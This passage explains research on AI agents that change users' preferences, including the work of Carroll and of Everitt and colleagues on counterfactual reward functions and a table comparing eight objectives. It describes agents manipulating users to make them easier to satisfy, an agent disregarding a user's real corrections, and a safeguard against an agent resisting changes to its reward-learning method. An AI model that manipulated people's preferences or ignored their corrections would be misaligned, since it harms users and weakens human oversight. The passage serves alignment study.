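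Starting the simulation with new users removes this error but can leave another. In the log, 57% of the people who joined as sport fans switched within a year. If the old recommender showed nearly everyone the same politics-heavy page, the log contains no comparison for telling whether the page changed their tastes or they changed naturally. The model may then predict that 57% of new sport fans would switch even if they were shown random articles. An agent trained on that prediction will show politics to people who came for sport. Some of them will switch as a result, so the next log will appear to confirm the model's prediction.

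To address the problem of the starting point, Carroll and colleagues propose a second network that infers users' initial preferences from their later behaviour, so that the simulation can begin before the old system had any effect. The network does not infer other parts of a person's state of mind, such as what they have come to expect from the site. It also does not solve the problem of missing comparisons. This was less of a problem in their experiment because half the data came from a policy that showed the random recommender's mix 80% of the time. A site that has always personalised its pages would first have to run the default policy on some new users.

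### Corrections that the default world lacks

The calculation can also discard a change that the user is right to make. Suppose a household agent buys a new cleaning product that gives the user a rash, and the user tells the agent never to buy it again. Under a default policy of buying nothing, the user would not have come across the product or forbidden it, so the counterfactual reward function still permits buying it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may ignore a real update if the user would not have made it under the default policy.

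This fault has the same source as the method's safety. The calculation removes any change in the user's wishes that the agent caused, whether it came from manipulation or from experience. A designer could choose a default policy under which users learn more, but would have to foresee what those users might need to learn.

Everitt and colleagues suggest, as a safeguard, making the agent TI-ignoring about its method of learning the reward, so that it has no reason to resist changes to that method. If the agent starts to ignore sensible corrections, the user can switch it to a method that follows the current reward function.

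### Whose preferences should count?

Better estimates would not settle which preferences an agent ought to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, assume that the designer knows exactly how a person's preferences would change under every policy. They then compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each:

| Preferences that score each step | Main weakness |
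|---|---|
| Those the person has at that step | It can pay to make the person easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | It can pay to manipulate the person even over a single step |
| Those the person had at the start | The person can't change their mind |
| Those the person would have had without the agent | The agent can't help the person develop better ones |
| Those at that step, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
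| Those at that step, ignoring later steps | The agent is less capable, and some influence takes only one step |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set that is |
| All those the person could come to have, each of which must favour the agent over inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The fourth objective is the closest to a counterfactual reward function. It rules out improvement, and it can also lead an agent to change people for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. Without the agent, he would never try and would keep the ambition. An agent that acts on this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then rates every step at −10. The agent earns no reward for changing his preferences. The change is a side effect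 of giving him what he would have wanted without its influence.

The last objective in the table prevents this, because the agent may act only if none of the man's possible selves would prefer that it had done nothing. But people's possible selves often disagree. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who dislikes conspiracy theories but would want to see them constantly if he came to believe in them. Every step that pleases one version of him displeases the other, so the only policy the objective allows is to do nothing.
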